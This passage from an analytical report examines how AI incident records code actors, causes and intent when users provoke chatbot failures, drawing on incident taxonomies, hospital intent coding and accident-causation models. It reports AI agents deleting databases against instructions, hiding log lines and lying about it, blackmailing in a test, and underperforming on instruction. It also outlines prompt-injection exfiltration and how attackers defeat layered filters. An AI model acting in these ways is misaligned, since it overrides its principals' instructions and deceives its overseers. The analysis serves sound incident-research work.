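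The man in the furniture shop case is harder to classify. He attacked the chatbot, but he may never have meant any harm to the woman, and Hoffmann counts only malicious use as misuse. Bakke may not have meant any harm either when he played his joke on the dealer. For pranks like these, "attack" alone may be the most accurate code, although it sounds more serious than what happened.

The line is also unclear when the provoker manipulates a system without bypassing a safeguard. Members of antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", so that Google's image search returned the pictures to anyone who searched for that phrase. Hoffmann counts this as misuse, as she does the mass reporting on TikTok, because the groups exploited the way the search normally works. That suggests testing whether the provoker exploited a normal function or broke a protection. The test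 works reasonably well for a search engine but is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot's normal function is to follow users' instructions and a jailbreak is also an instruction.

A provoker's presence can also keep other causes out of the record. Hoffmann describes integration harm as harm from a system that nobody is attacking or misusing. The shop's decision to put all its visitors into one conversation looks like a textbook case, since it put a chatbot in the wrong setting, but on a strict reading it no longer counts once the man starts coaxing the chatbot. AI failure is hard to record for a similar reason. Hoffmann describes it as behaviour that the developer, the deployer and the user generally did not expect, and the man was hoping for this behaviour. Her general rule is that mechanisms can overlap, so a coder could still record both alongside the provocation, which would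 be better practice for a provoked failure.

AI failure was the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's random sample, with 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, almost a quarter of the sample, she could not tell harm by design from misuse, usually because outsiders did not know which model someone had used. It was therefore unclear whether the developer shared the user's harmful purpose.

Hoffmann argues that intentional harms are easier to address, because a motivated person gives investigators a precise cause to target. This holds for a fraudster whose accounts a company can close, but less so for a jailbreak that anyone can copy, since banning one person from a shop's website would leave the same weakness open to the next visitor.

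### Causal roles in the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues ask a narrower question in AIR, their catalogue of events involving AI agents. They record who took the step that had the consequence and give each record exactly one of four causal roles.

| Causal role | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
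| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Someone only elicited a response | 2 | 0 |

Someone who merely got a chatbot to swear seems to fit the last role. That role appears in only two records, presumably because AIR leaves out most text-only jailbreaks.

None of the roles is specifically for the person who provokes the failure. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and an agent obeys them by sending out private files, the agent counts as the one that acted, even though the attacker planned it. Kumar and colleagues apply this rule even when the agent only fetches something from the web, if no human choice came in between. The attacker's part goes into another field, which records how the event began. Its values include direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, misuse, and autonomous action without an adversary.

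This arrangement suits provoked failures better than a single field for the main cause, because it can record both the agent's act and the attacker's trigger. But readers have to use both fields, because the share of records involving harm varies within a role, as it does across the whole catalogue. Among the 380 records in which the agent acted, 77 of the 82 with no adversary (94%) involved harm, compared with 47 of the other 298 (16%).

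The role itself can be debatable. Suppose an agent describes a risky command misleadingly and its user clicks "approve". A coder could decide either that the agent acted or that a person acted on its output. In AIR, 113 of the 487 records have a flag for such doubts.

Kumar and colleagues tested how much these doubts affect the 33% figure for harm in the agent-acted group. They first left out every flagged record, which removed 65 records from the group, 24 of them with harm. Of the remaining 315 records, 100 involved harm, or 32%, so leaving out the flagged records barely changed the figure.

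They then calculated the lowest and highest possible shares, given the doubts about the flagged records. For the lowest, they moved flagged records with harm out of the group and flagged records without harm into it. For the highest, they did the opposite. The share could range from 27% to 42%. Reclassifying only the 65 flagged records already in the group would give a range of about 28% to 37%, so including the flagged records in other roles mainly raises the upper limit.

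The range shows how far the figure could move if coders resolved every doubtful case in the same direction, which is unlikely. It is not a statistical margin of error, but it is wide enough to make small differences between roles unreliable. For example, harm is nine percentage points more common in records where the AI was the target than in those where the agent acted, and different decisions about flagged records could remove that gap. The test covers only the doubts that somebody flagged. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no figure for coder agreement.

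### Several actors in one record

People who record computer-security breaches have long allowed for more than one culprit. Their main vocabulary is VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), which the telecoms company Verizon uses in its annual report on data breaches. Verizon's *Appendix A* (2024) defines a threat actor as whoever is behind the event.

The security firm Rapid7 (2015) sums up the structure of a VERIS record as "Actors take Actions, Assets have Attributes". Because one actor often takes many actions, the record has several levels and does not fit easily into a single spreadsheet row. In *Getting Started with VERIS*, the coder answers separate yes-or-no questions about whether the incident involved an external actor, an internal actor, a partner, or an actor of unknown type, and can answer yes to more than one. VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014) adds that coders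 can select several motives and assign different motives to an insider and an outsider in the same incident.

Suppose a resentful employee of the furniture shop posts the chatbot's confidential instructions online, and a stranger uses them to make the chatbot insult customers. In VERIS, the coder would record both an internal and an external actor, with a grudge as the employee's motive and some other motive for the stranger. In the MIT taxonomy, the single code "Human" would cover both people.

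However, the rules about who counts as an actor are stricter than the form suggests. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) includes people who merely contribute to an incident, even unintentionally, but excludes anyone whose only role was a contributory error, such as an employee who misconfigured an application that someone else later broke into. Verizon's *VERIS Actors* similarly counts a supplier or other business partner as an actor only if it initiated the incident, even if the attacker got in through that partner.

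Under these rules, the original furniture shop case has one actor, the man, who is external. The staff who put all the visitors into one conversation don't count as actors because their error was contributory. The software company supplied the weakness that the man exploited, but it doesn't count either because it initiated nothing. AIID's Chevrolet record does the reverse, naming the companies and omitting the provoker.

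In practice, coders seldom record more than one kind of actor. *VISN Forum 2024 April Incident Insights* (2024), from OVIC, the information regulator of the Australian state of Victoria, includes Verizon slides with figures for breaches in the Asia-Pacific region. External actors took part in 92% of these breaches, internal actors in 9% and partners in 2%. The figures add up to more than 100% because about 2% of breaches had more than one kind of actor. That 2% may reflect how breaches usually happen, but the exclusion of contributory errors must also lower it.

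Each VERIS record takes one victim's point of view, so when an attack on one organisation leads to an attack on another, Verizon's researchers make two linked entries. In the example in Verizon's *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us*, separate entries let them focus on blocking malicious software for one victim and on stronger login checks for the other. The same method could work for a jailbreak, with an entry for the software company focused on the model's resistance to coaxing and a linked entry for the shop focused on the shared conversation.

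To use VERIS for AI incidents more generally, its maintainers would have to decide how to classify the AI. The actor questions cover outsiders, insiders and partners, so a coder would presumably treat a chatbot as an asset that someone acted on. That works well enough for a jailbreak, where a person did act on the chatbot, but it fits badly when an agent deletes a database that everyone had told it to leave alone. The maintainers would also need to let coders name people whose only involvement was a contributory error. If coders could record both the AI and these people as actors, a record of the furniture shop incident could list the man, the chatbot, the shop and the software company, each with its own action, and give a motive only for the man.

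## How incident records code intent

The main classifications of AI incidents have one intent field for the whole event. In a provoked failure the parties want different things, so the right code depends on whose intention the coder decides to describe. A coder needs a separate intent entry for each party to record a motive only for the man in the furniture shop.

### An expected outcome of whose goal?

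As the DPD case showed, the MIT taxonomy counts a harm as intentional if the source presents it as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but doesn't specify whose goal. The AI Incident Database's page about the taxonomy gives one example of an intentional outcome, an AI system programmed to act deceptively, and one of an unintentional outcome, a system that picks up biases from incomplete training data. In both examples the goal evidently belongs to whoever built the system. The taxonomy uses "Other" for cases where the intent is unclear or could be read either way.

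In a jailbreak the choice of goal is less obvious, and the furniture shop's evening looks different from each standpoint:

| Whose goal | The goal | Rude replies to the man | The insult to the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's | To make the chatbot rude | Intentional | Intentional only if he expected another customer to get the same treatment |
| The shop's | To help customers | Unintentional | Unintentional |
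| The model's | To do what the man's messages asked, if it had a goal at all | Intentional | Unclear |

The row for the model is the least certain. If its goal was to follow the shop's instructions, even the rude replies to the man were unintentional. If language models have no goals, the intent field can't apply to them.

The word "expected" causes another problem, because people expect many results they don't want. Suppose the chatbot had insulted two customers the week before. The staff could then have expected a third insult while hoping to avoid it. Read literally, the definition would make that insult an intentional outcome of keeping the channel open, although most people would call the staff careless.

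Mylius's automatic classification put 560 incidents (57%) under "Unintentional", 416 (42%) under "Intentional" and 12 (1%) under "Other". These totals don't show how many intentional incidents had "AI" as their main cause, but we can work out a minimum. Only 289 incidents have "Human" or "Other" as their main cause, so even if all of those were intentional, the other 127 intentional incidents must have "AI" as theirs. That is 31% of the intentional incidents and 18% of those with AI as the main cause. The true number is higher if any of the "Human" incidents were unintentional. If carelessness by developers or operators caused 60 of them, for example, it would be at least 187.

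The classification gives little support for reading "AI" and "Intentional" together as meaning that an AI system set out to do harm. It has a subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals, within a wider domain of system failures that contains 261 incidents. Of those, 253 are in the subdomain for lack of capability or robustness, so at most 8 can involve an AI pursuing its own goals. At least 119 of the 127 incidents coded "AI" and "Intentional" must therefore be about something else.

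Most of these records probably combine one party's act with another party's aim. If a fraudster has a chatbot write a convincing lie, the chatbot generates the harmful content, but the fraudster intends it. The aim can also be a company's. Hoffmann cites accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search and recommendation software to favour their own products. The software made the harmful choices, but the alleged purpose was the company's. "AI, Intentional" would fit both this kind of case, which a competition regulator might act on, and a jailbroken chatbot, which calls for better safeguards. Some of the records may also be classifier errors.

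"Intentional" also does not mean malicious. The domain for malicious actors and misuse contains 283 incidents, so at least 133 of the intentional ones must be in other domains, such as discrimination or privacy.

The share of intentional incidents also depends on the version of the data. It is about half on the MIT AI Risk Repository's incident page, which covers the full database. The labels there come from a language-model pipeline run by the firm Arcola AI, and the page's curators advise readers to treat patterns in them as indicative and to check them with further analysis. Newer incidents may explain why the share here is higher than 42%, since the most common purpose of the AI systems in the full set is making deepfake videos, which is usually deliberate.

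### Intent in the two CSET taxonomies

CSET's annotators have used two intent fields, and both come closer than MIT's to settling whose intention counts. The first belongs to a taxonomy that dates from 2021 and was used to annotate 100 incidents, according to Hoffmann and Frase's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). Annotators chose "Deliberate or expected" if the system had acted more or less as expected by at least one responsible party, meaning one with operational control over the system or over those who had such control. They chose "Accident" if the harm arose from unexpected behaviour, and "Unclear" if the evidence was thin or contradictory. The AI Incident Database shows 72 incidents coded as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as deliberate or expected.

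Under this rule, the insult from the furniture shop's chatbot would be an accident, because the shop ran the chatbot and didn't expect it to be rude. The man's intent wouldn't matter. A coder could argue that it should count, because someone who hijacks a chatbot has taken operational control of it. That is plausible for the Twitter bot that repeated whatever strangers told it to, but it stretches the meaning of "operational control" to include a man who only coaxed a chatbot into being rude.

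In the second taxonomy, also on the AI Incident Database's website, annotators answer "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" If they answer yes, they also record whether the reported harm was the expected one. This separates a weapon that hits its target from one that hits a passer-by, which neither the MIT field nor CSET's earlier one can do. The answer is no for the furniture shop, but also for a biased hiring tool and a self-driving car that fails to brake, so the field can't separate provoked failures from ordinary ones.

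Criminal use of a general-purpose model is harder to code. The fraudster's chatbot wasn't developed for fraud, but he arguably deployed it for fraud, and AIID's current guide would list him as a deployer. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms*, an overview for general readers, counts misuse by criminals and "bad actors" as intentional harm. An annotator who took the second taxonomy's question to be about the system's design would answer no for the same event. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is about the user's aim and the second is about the system's purpose, so combining counts based on them would mix different things.

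Hoffmann's six mechanisms handle this better because the three intentional ones are distinguished by who meant the harm. She keeps the simple division into intentional and unintentional because it helps identify whose behaviour a remedy has to change. For a provoked failure, naming the party is at least as useful as labelling the failure "intentional".

### Degrees between accident and malice

Hoffmann counts doubtful cases as unintentional when harm by design is hard to tell from integration harm, so the doubt is about the intent of a developer or deployer. A provoker's aim is often easier to establish, as it was with Bakke. Applying the same default to provokers would discard evidence the coder already has.

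Counting unclear cases as unintentional by default also hides how much doubt there was. CSET's first annotators found intent unclear in 24 of their 100 incidents. Under this default, the 100 would have been recorded as 96 accidents and 4 deliberate or expected cases. If all 24 unclear cases were in fact deliberate, the deliberate or expected share would be 28%. A fair summary of what the annotators knew is therefore a range of 4% to 28%, rather than a count of 96 accidents.

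Hoffmann suggests that later work could represent her spectrum of intent in more detail. One way to do this is to order the degrees by a person's attitude to the harm, and to place the man and the shop separately:

| Degree | Attitude to the harm | The man | The shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Could not reasonably have foreseen it | A notice told him that the conversation was private | Its thorough tests had given no sign of the weakness |
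| Negligence | Should have foreseen it but didn't | He never noticed that other customers were in the channel | It never considered what visitors might do in a shared conversation |
| Recklessness | Foresaw the risk and went ahead | He saw customers arriving and carried on | It kept the channel open after two earlier insults |
| Malice | Wanted it | He waited for someone to insult | It wanted to drive away customers who complained |

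Curiosity, mischief and research are reasons for provoking a system, not attitudes to harm, so they have typical places in this order but no fixed ones. A researcher who tests a model on an isolated computer is close to the accident end, because any harm to outsiders would be hard to foresee. If she connects the same model to the internet without considering whom it might reach, she is negligent. Curious users seldom go further than negligence, since most of them want to see what the chatbot will do and give no thought to anyone else.

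Mischief can involve more than one attitude to harm. A prankster usually wants to embarrass somebody a little, so he intends a small part of the harm and may be reckless about the rest. A single label would misclassify a joke like Bakke's as either an attack or an accident. Recording the motive and the attitude to harm separately would avoid both mistakes.

### How hospitals code unknown intent

Hospitals also have to code intent from incomplete accounts, and researchers have measured the effects of miscoding. US hospitals use a version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Its code for the external cause of an injury combines a mechanism, such as a firearm or a knife, with an intent. For a gunshot wound, the main options for intent are accident, assault, self-harm, legal intervention (such as a police shooting) and undetermined.

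Unlike the MIT field, these categories specify whose intent is recorded. Self-harm refers to the patient's intent, and assault refers to somebody else's. A closer equivalent for AI incidents would replace "intentional" with values such as "provoked by a user" or "intended by the developer".

Until September 2015, US guidance told coders to choose "undetermined" if the medical record didn't describe the intent. Since then, it has told them to choose "accident". Miller, Azrael and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding*, checked the accuracy of the resulting codes at three large trauma centres, two in one Massachusetts hospital system and one run by the University of Washington. For 1,227 gunshot cases from October 2015 to December 2019, team members read the medical record, assigned an intent using a detailed manual and compared it with the hospital's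 code.

| Intent | Hospital codes | Researchers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 581 (47%) | 837 (68%) |
| Accident | 432 (35%) | 168 (14%) |
| Self-harm | 119 (10%) | 124 (10%) |
| Legal intervention | 32 (3%) | 43 (4%) |
| Undetermined | 55 (4%) | 55 (4%) |
| More than one intent | 8 (1%) | 0 |

Hospital coders had recorded 234 of the 837 assaults, or 28%, as accidents. Assaults were so common that these miscoded cases outnumbered the correctly coded accidents, and only 148 of the 432 cases with an accident code were accidents on review. A researcher who used the hospital codes to study gun accidents would mostly have been studying assaults. Miller and colleagues think this helps to explain the odd earlier finding that patients with supposedly accidental wounds were nearly as likely to be arrested later for violent crime as patients with assault wounds.

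The totals for undetermined intent match only by coincidence. Of the 55 cases that the researchers couldn't decide, the hospitals had coded 32 as accidents and only 3 as undetermined. The hospitals had assigned a definite intent to most of the unknown cases, which can't be seen from the totals.

The default explains only part of the problem. Hospitals coded as accidents 35% of the assaults that the researchers had to infer from circumstances, such as several gunshot wounds, and 22% of the assaults that the medical record explicitly described as violence. Miller and colleagues found a similar but milder pattern before 2015, when the default was "undetermined".

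The same hospitals also employ trauma registrars, whose job includes recording how each injury happened. Where registry data were available, registrars correctly identified 96% of the assaults. The coders who produce the hospital figures are hired for billing, and the code for intent brings in no money. People seem able to code intent well from ordinary records when it is part of their job.

The researchers checked the codes against their own judgements, and no independent record of the truth exists. The three urban trauma centres may also differ from other hospitals. However, the codes also overcount accidents nationally. In a national sample for 2016, half of the gunshot injuries were coded as accidents, while the share of accidents in better sources is below 20%.

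Miller and colleagues looked for one coding mistake that is relevant to the woman in the furniture shop. Under the coding rules, a bystander's wound counts as an assault even if the gunman was aiming at someone else, but a coder may mistake it for an accident. The rules assign intent to the violent act, regardless of who is hit. By analogy, if the man had directed the chatbot to insult another customer and it insulted the woman instead, the insult to her would be intentional. If he had only wanted rude replies for himself, he would not have been attacking anyone, so the insult to her would not count as intentional under this rule.

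Changing the default would create other errors. Miller and colleagues favour "assault" for firearm injuries because it is the most probable intent. *EMS injury cause codes more accurate than emergency department visit ICD-10-CM codes*, a North Carolina study, describes two proposals then under review, one to make "assault" the default and the other to make it "undetermined". According to the study, the first could greatly overstate the number of assaults, while the second would make it harder to track injuries by intent.

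For AI incidents, "undetermined" looks like the better choice, because the databases are small enough for readers to look up doubtful cases and the most probable intent of a provoker isn't known. Coders would also need to use it. CSET's annotators found intent unclear in 24 of 100 incidents, but the automatic MIT classification put only 12 of 988 under "Other". The comparison is loose because the incidents and definitions differ. Still, news reports are unlikely to have become that much clearer about what people intended, so the software has probably assigned an intent in cases that human annotators would have marked unclear.

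### Ascribing intent to a model

Someone coding a shooting doesn't have to consider what the gun intended, but the same question is harder to avoid with AI agents because 92 of the failures in AIR had no adversary. If an agent deletes a database against everyone's instructions, either the agent intended the deletion or nobody did.

A common argument for ascribing goals to a model is that it helps predict the model's behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because that is the most effective way to predict and explain what it does. People already do this with animals and chess computers.

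In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein apply a stronger version, on which a system really has beliefs and desires if those best explain its behaviour and the behaviour is sufficiently complex. Their best evidence comes from coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a plan and then follow it. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification, and hard to describe its work as briefly any other way.

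*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) concludes that two arguments sceptics often make are not decisive, partly because each tends to assume what it is meant to prove. The first is that models fail in ways that a real thinker wouldn't, and the second is that they are only products of training on text. The paper's conclusion leaves open whether models have intentions.

Goldstein and Levinstein also have doubts, because an agent's goals come from its user's prompt and each session starts without memories of the last. They think instability may be the most serious problem, because slightly rewording a request can change a model's behaviour so much that no single goal seems to explain it. They suggest that each session may create a separate agent with its own desires, or that one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce all the variation in behaviour, but they leave the question open.

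These doubts matter most for jailbreaks, which exploit a model's sensitivity to wording. If each session creates a new agent, the man spent an hour creating one that aimed to be rude. Its aim was a copy of his, so recording it as a second intention would add little. If the model's steady goal is to please users, the insult to the woman is hard to explain, because it can't have pleased her.

An insult also normally involves meaning something by one's words, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can do that. According to the overview, Montemayor argued that GPT-3 lacked such communicative intentions because it had no communicative goals and couldn't take part in a shared purpose. Attah replied that language models may have them in a weak sense, which depends on the range of choices available to the system.

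*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025), makes the best-known case against reading intentions into provoked behaviour. It compares research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a model's makers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to hold conversations with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed recordings of the sessions and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see.

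Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research has repeated several of these mistakes. It relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. In one study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and when it did, they warned that models could hide their abilities. But the model may simply have been following instructions. In another, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had closed off other ways of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure.

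They also object to describing such results in terms of beliefs and desires. A model can play many roles, and they compare it to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. The performance reveals little about what the actor wants and doesn't predict how he will behave offstage. They argue that to call a false statement deception, researchers need to show that the model misled someone while keeping an accurate picture of the facts.

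This criticism is strong for provoked failures, because the provoker supplies the aim that a coder would attribute to the model. It doesn't show that models have no intentions, and Summerfield and colleagues say that scheming may be possible. The comparison with an actor can also support the opposite conclusion. Audiences can't follow a play without talking about what the gangster wants, and a customer who uses a chatbot meets only the character. A coder could therefore attribute an aim to the chatbot's character in one conversation without attributing anything lasting to the model. This description would be accurate, but a developer could learn little from it about the next conversation.

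Another response to the complaint about contrived tests is to look for the same behaviour where no researcher has arranged it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this in *Scheming in the wild*, analysing more than 183,000 conversation records shared on X. They scored candidate incidents out of nine for signs of scheming or related behaviour, kept those with at least five points and removed duplicates, which left 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the topic doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

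These incidents are better evidence of what happens in ordinary use than a staged blackmail plot is, but weaker evidence of intent. The count includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which need not involve concealment, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also define misalignment to include actions that go against company policy, which would cover a jailbroken reply that gave the user exactly what he asked for, unless the screening removed such cases. A screenshot may also leave out the earlier messages in which a user set the model up. Shaffer Shane and colleagues answer the charge that scheming appears only in laboratories, but they do not settle when behaviour justifies talk of goals.

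Looking inside a model might help an investigator judge its intent, but for now the investigator would still need behavioural evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein are fairly hopeful about this approach because researchers can inspect a model's internal states far more completely than a person's. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider such methods too fragile to establish beliefs or intentions without support from behaviour.

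Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe what that evidence could look like. They distinguish deception that works as a reflex from deception that depends on what the deceiver thinks others believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, or it may be trying to mislead its owner. One way to find out is to see what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, a learned habit is the more likely explanation. With a model, researchers can change the prompt to alter what the model has been led to believe, then see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

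In the earlier invented example, a model deleted lines from a log on a developer's real servers and lied about it. The engineer could repeat the job with a log that didn't get in the way, block the deletion to see whether the model found another way to hide the same lines, or tell the model that a second copy of the log existed. If the model deleted lines only when they were in its way, looked for other methods when blocked, and stopped lying when a lie was bound to fail, "the model intended to hide them" would be a useful description because it would predict what the model does next. If the model deleted the same lines every time, a habit from training would be a better explanation.

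Even these tests may not settle the matter. Smith and colleagues warn that the evidence may fit several accounts of a current model's beliefs and goals equally well. They also find it unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character on request is really deceiving anyone.

An editor working from news stories can't run any of these tests, so the sensible entry for the model's intent is usually "undetermined", next to a plain description of what people had told the model to do and what it did. In the furniture shop case, that description would include the man's hour of coaxing, which is probably the best evidence of intent anyone will have.

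## How safety science traces causes past the last person to act

An investigator who asks why the furniture shop's chatbot insulted a customer can start with the man who coaxed it. If she keeps asking why, she will reach the shared conversation, the manager who chose it, the thin guidance he got from the software company, and the sales targets that left no time to write better guidance. The chain of events has no natural stopping point. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argued that the causes people identify after an accident depend on a pragmatic rule for when to stop the analysis.

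People rarely state their stop rule, but they tend to stop tracing causes when they reach one that is familiar enough to pass for an explanation or that they know how to fix. A human act often meets both conditions, because everyone knows that people make mistakes and a manager can always retrain or dismiss someone. A provoker's message is an even more tempting place to stop because it is deliberate, it appears in the chat log just before the failure, and the shop can block his account in a minute.

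MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* retells a case from the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer. Over seven years in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railroad workers died and 170,000 became disabled while coupling trains. Managers blamed the workers' errors. Then the government outlawed coupling by hand, and the death rate fell. Many of the workers probably had made errors, so the managers may have been right about the last step in each accident. But they stopped there instead of tracing the accidents back to hand coupling, which, unlike human error, they could have eliminated.

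### How the accident model shapes the findings

An investigator's stop rule depends partly on her accident model, her set of assumptions about how accidents happen. In the domino model of the 1930s, an injury is the last of five falling dominoes, and one of the earlier ones is the "fault of the person". According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, most of the dominoes direct attention to the person as the cause. An investigator who works backwards from the injury will therefore usually conclude that a worker was careless.

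Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined the models behind eight accident investigation manuals. All eight used "complex linear" models, in which several factors, generally people, technology, organisation and information, combine along a chain that leads to the accident. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect its model's assumptions, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix. They studied manuals and did not compare investigations of the same accident, so their evidence is strongest on what investigators are told to look for.

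The same thing could easily happen with a jailbreak. A security team whose manual begins with the attacker will find an attacker and block him, while machine-learning engineers will find a weakness in the model and retrain it. Both teams may miss that the shop put strangers into one conversation.

### The Swiss cheese model and attackers

The best-known complex linear model is psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each slice of cheese is a barrier between a hazard and a victim, and the holes are weaknesses in the barrier. Harm occurs when holes in all the slices line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* describes two kinds of hole. Active failures are errors or violations by frontline workers. Latent failures, also called latent conditions, are problems further back in the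 chain of causes, such as poor management decisions or flawed technical design.

The shop's shared conversation and the chatbot's vulnerability to coaxing are both latent conditions. In this picture, the man can only be the hazard that the barriers should have stopped. His coaxing isn't an active failure, because he doesn't work for the shop and he succeeded at what he was trying to do.

In the model, the holes also line up by chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that they open and close at random, and that the model draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". This fits accidental errors, such as those of a tired nurse, better than attacks, because an attacker searches for the holes.

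Suppose a chatbot has three independent filters, and each misses one malicious message in ten. A malicious message then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. An attacker who sends 1,000 different messages has a 63% chance that at least one gets through. If he can see which filter stopped him and keep the wording that got past the others, he needs about ten attempts per filter, or about 30 in all. An investigator who treated the breach as a one-in-a-thousand accident would badly underestimate the chance of another.

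### From slip to sabotage

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, sorts unsafe acts mainly by what the person intended. His classes fit the shop's staff easily:

| Class | Did the person intend the act? | Did the person intend the harm? | Example at the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | No | No | An employee pastes the wrong file into the chatbot's instructions |
| Mistake | Yes | No | A manager chooses a shared conversation because he thinks customers will help each other |
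| Violation | Yes, knowing that it breaks a rule | No | An employee skips a required test to meet the launch date |
| Sabotage | Yes | Yes | An employee rewrites the instructions so that the chatbot insults customers |

Reason (2008) divides violations further in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*. Some are routine short cuts, and others are "optimising" violations, which people commit for excitement or to show off, as when sailors steer close to another ship to relieve the boredom of a voyage. Situational violations happen when someone can't do the job without breaking the rule. For example, British Rail forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing the wagons together. But some couplings were so short that a shunter could connect them only as the wagons met and squeezed the buffers. In the company's last years, an unacceptable number of shunters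 died between the buffers each year.

Reason was writing about workers, but people who jailbreak chatbots commit the same kinds of violation. Bakke's one-dollar car deal looks like an optimising violation. A nurse who asks about dangerous doses, gets a refusal and then pretends to be writing a novel commits a situational one. Stronger safeguards might stop both of them, but a model that answers the nurse's honest question would be a better remedy in her case. Developers can't tell which of these problems to solve from a record labelled only "jailbreak".

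### The culpability test

Reason also offers a decision tree for judging how far someone deserves blame for an unsafe act. An investigator applies it separately to each act that contributed to an accident or a serious near miss. She first asks whether the person intended both the act and its consequences. If so, the act is probably sabotage or another crime, and Reason thinks the organisation probably can't handle it internally. Otherwise she asks whether the person had taken drugs or alcohol, and whether he knowingly broke a safety procedure. If he broke one, she checks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct.

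The next step is the substitution test, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone of comparable qualifications and experience, and asks whether the replacement would probably have acted differently. If not, blaming the person only obscures faults in the system. Someone who fails the test may still deserve little blame. A technician's faulty wiring contributed significantly to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. Reason thinks the technician's work would fail the test, but the man was largely self-taught and had picked up bad habits without adequate training or supervision, so the underlying fault lay with the railway.

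#### Substituting the model

With a chatbot, an investigator can run the substitution test instead of imagining it. She gives the shop's instructions and the man's hour of messages to several other models that were sold for similar work. If most also insult the woman, a different model would not have helped the shop much, and the investigator should look at the shared conversation or at training methods common to the whole industry. If most stay polite, this model has a weakness that its competitors lack.

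The comparison isn't quite fair, because the man chose each message in response to this chatbot's last reply. With another model he would have tried other things. A better test would give a provoker an hour with each model.

Passing the test also means less for a model than for a pilot. A mistake that any competent pilot would make is a reason to change the cockpit, because employers can't redesign people. But developers can redesign models, so if every model on the market fails after an hour of coaxing, all of them may fall short of a reasonable standard. The test is useful here for finding the weakness, since blaming the chatbot would achieve nothing.

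#### Substituting the deployer

For the shop, the substitute is another retailer of similar size and technical skill. If most such retailers would have put all their visitors into one conversation, the shop's choice was ordinary, and the investigator should ask what the software company had told its customers. If most would have used private chats, the shop fails the test, but it might still resemble the Clapham technician, because it may never have been warned about shared conversations.

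Reason later added a foresight test, which a person fails by knowingly doing something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation specialists, recommends applying this test first. A shop that kept the channel open after two earlier insults would probably fail it, even if other shops had done the same.

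#### Why the test doesn't suit the provoker

The substitution test gives an absurd result for someone who meant to do harm. Another fraudster with the same skills would probably have sent the same email, but that doesn't make the first one blameless. Reason's tree avoids this by putting the question of intention first, so a saboteur never reaches the substitution test. *A guide to using the fair culture flowchart*, from the railway company Network Rail, uses the same order, with a test for deliberate harm followed by tests for foresight, substitution and personal history.

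The man in the shop's channel is a less clear case, because he intended the rude replies but perhaps not the insult to the woman. If he didn't intend the insult, the next question in the tree is whether he knowingly broke a rule, such as a notice forbidding abuse of the chatbot. That question is sensible for a prankster, although Reason designed the tree for employees, who have training and procedures to follow.

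Reason estimates that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless. The estimate concerns people at work and doesn't apply to provoked AI failures, which by definition involve at least one deliberate act. It may still be a fair starting point for judging the staff of the shop and the software company.

### STAMP and CAST

Leveson thinks chains of failures are too narrow to explain modern accidents. Her alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), one of four systems methods that human-factors researchers widely use, according to *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019). *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a matter of control. A system has constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a chemical reactor, and a loss occurs when the system's parts interact in a way that violates a constraint.

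Each constraint needs a controller, which may be a person or a machine. The controller relies on a process model, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls, which it updates from feedback. If that picture is wrong, the controller can do something dangerous even though nothing has broken. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* makes the general point that unsafe interactions between components can cause an accident even when no component has failed.

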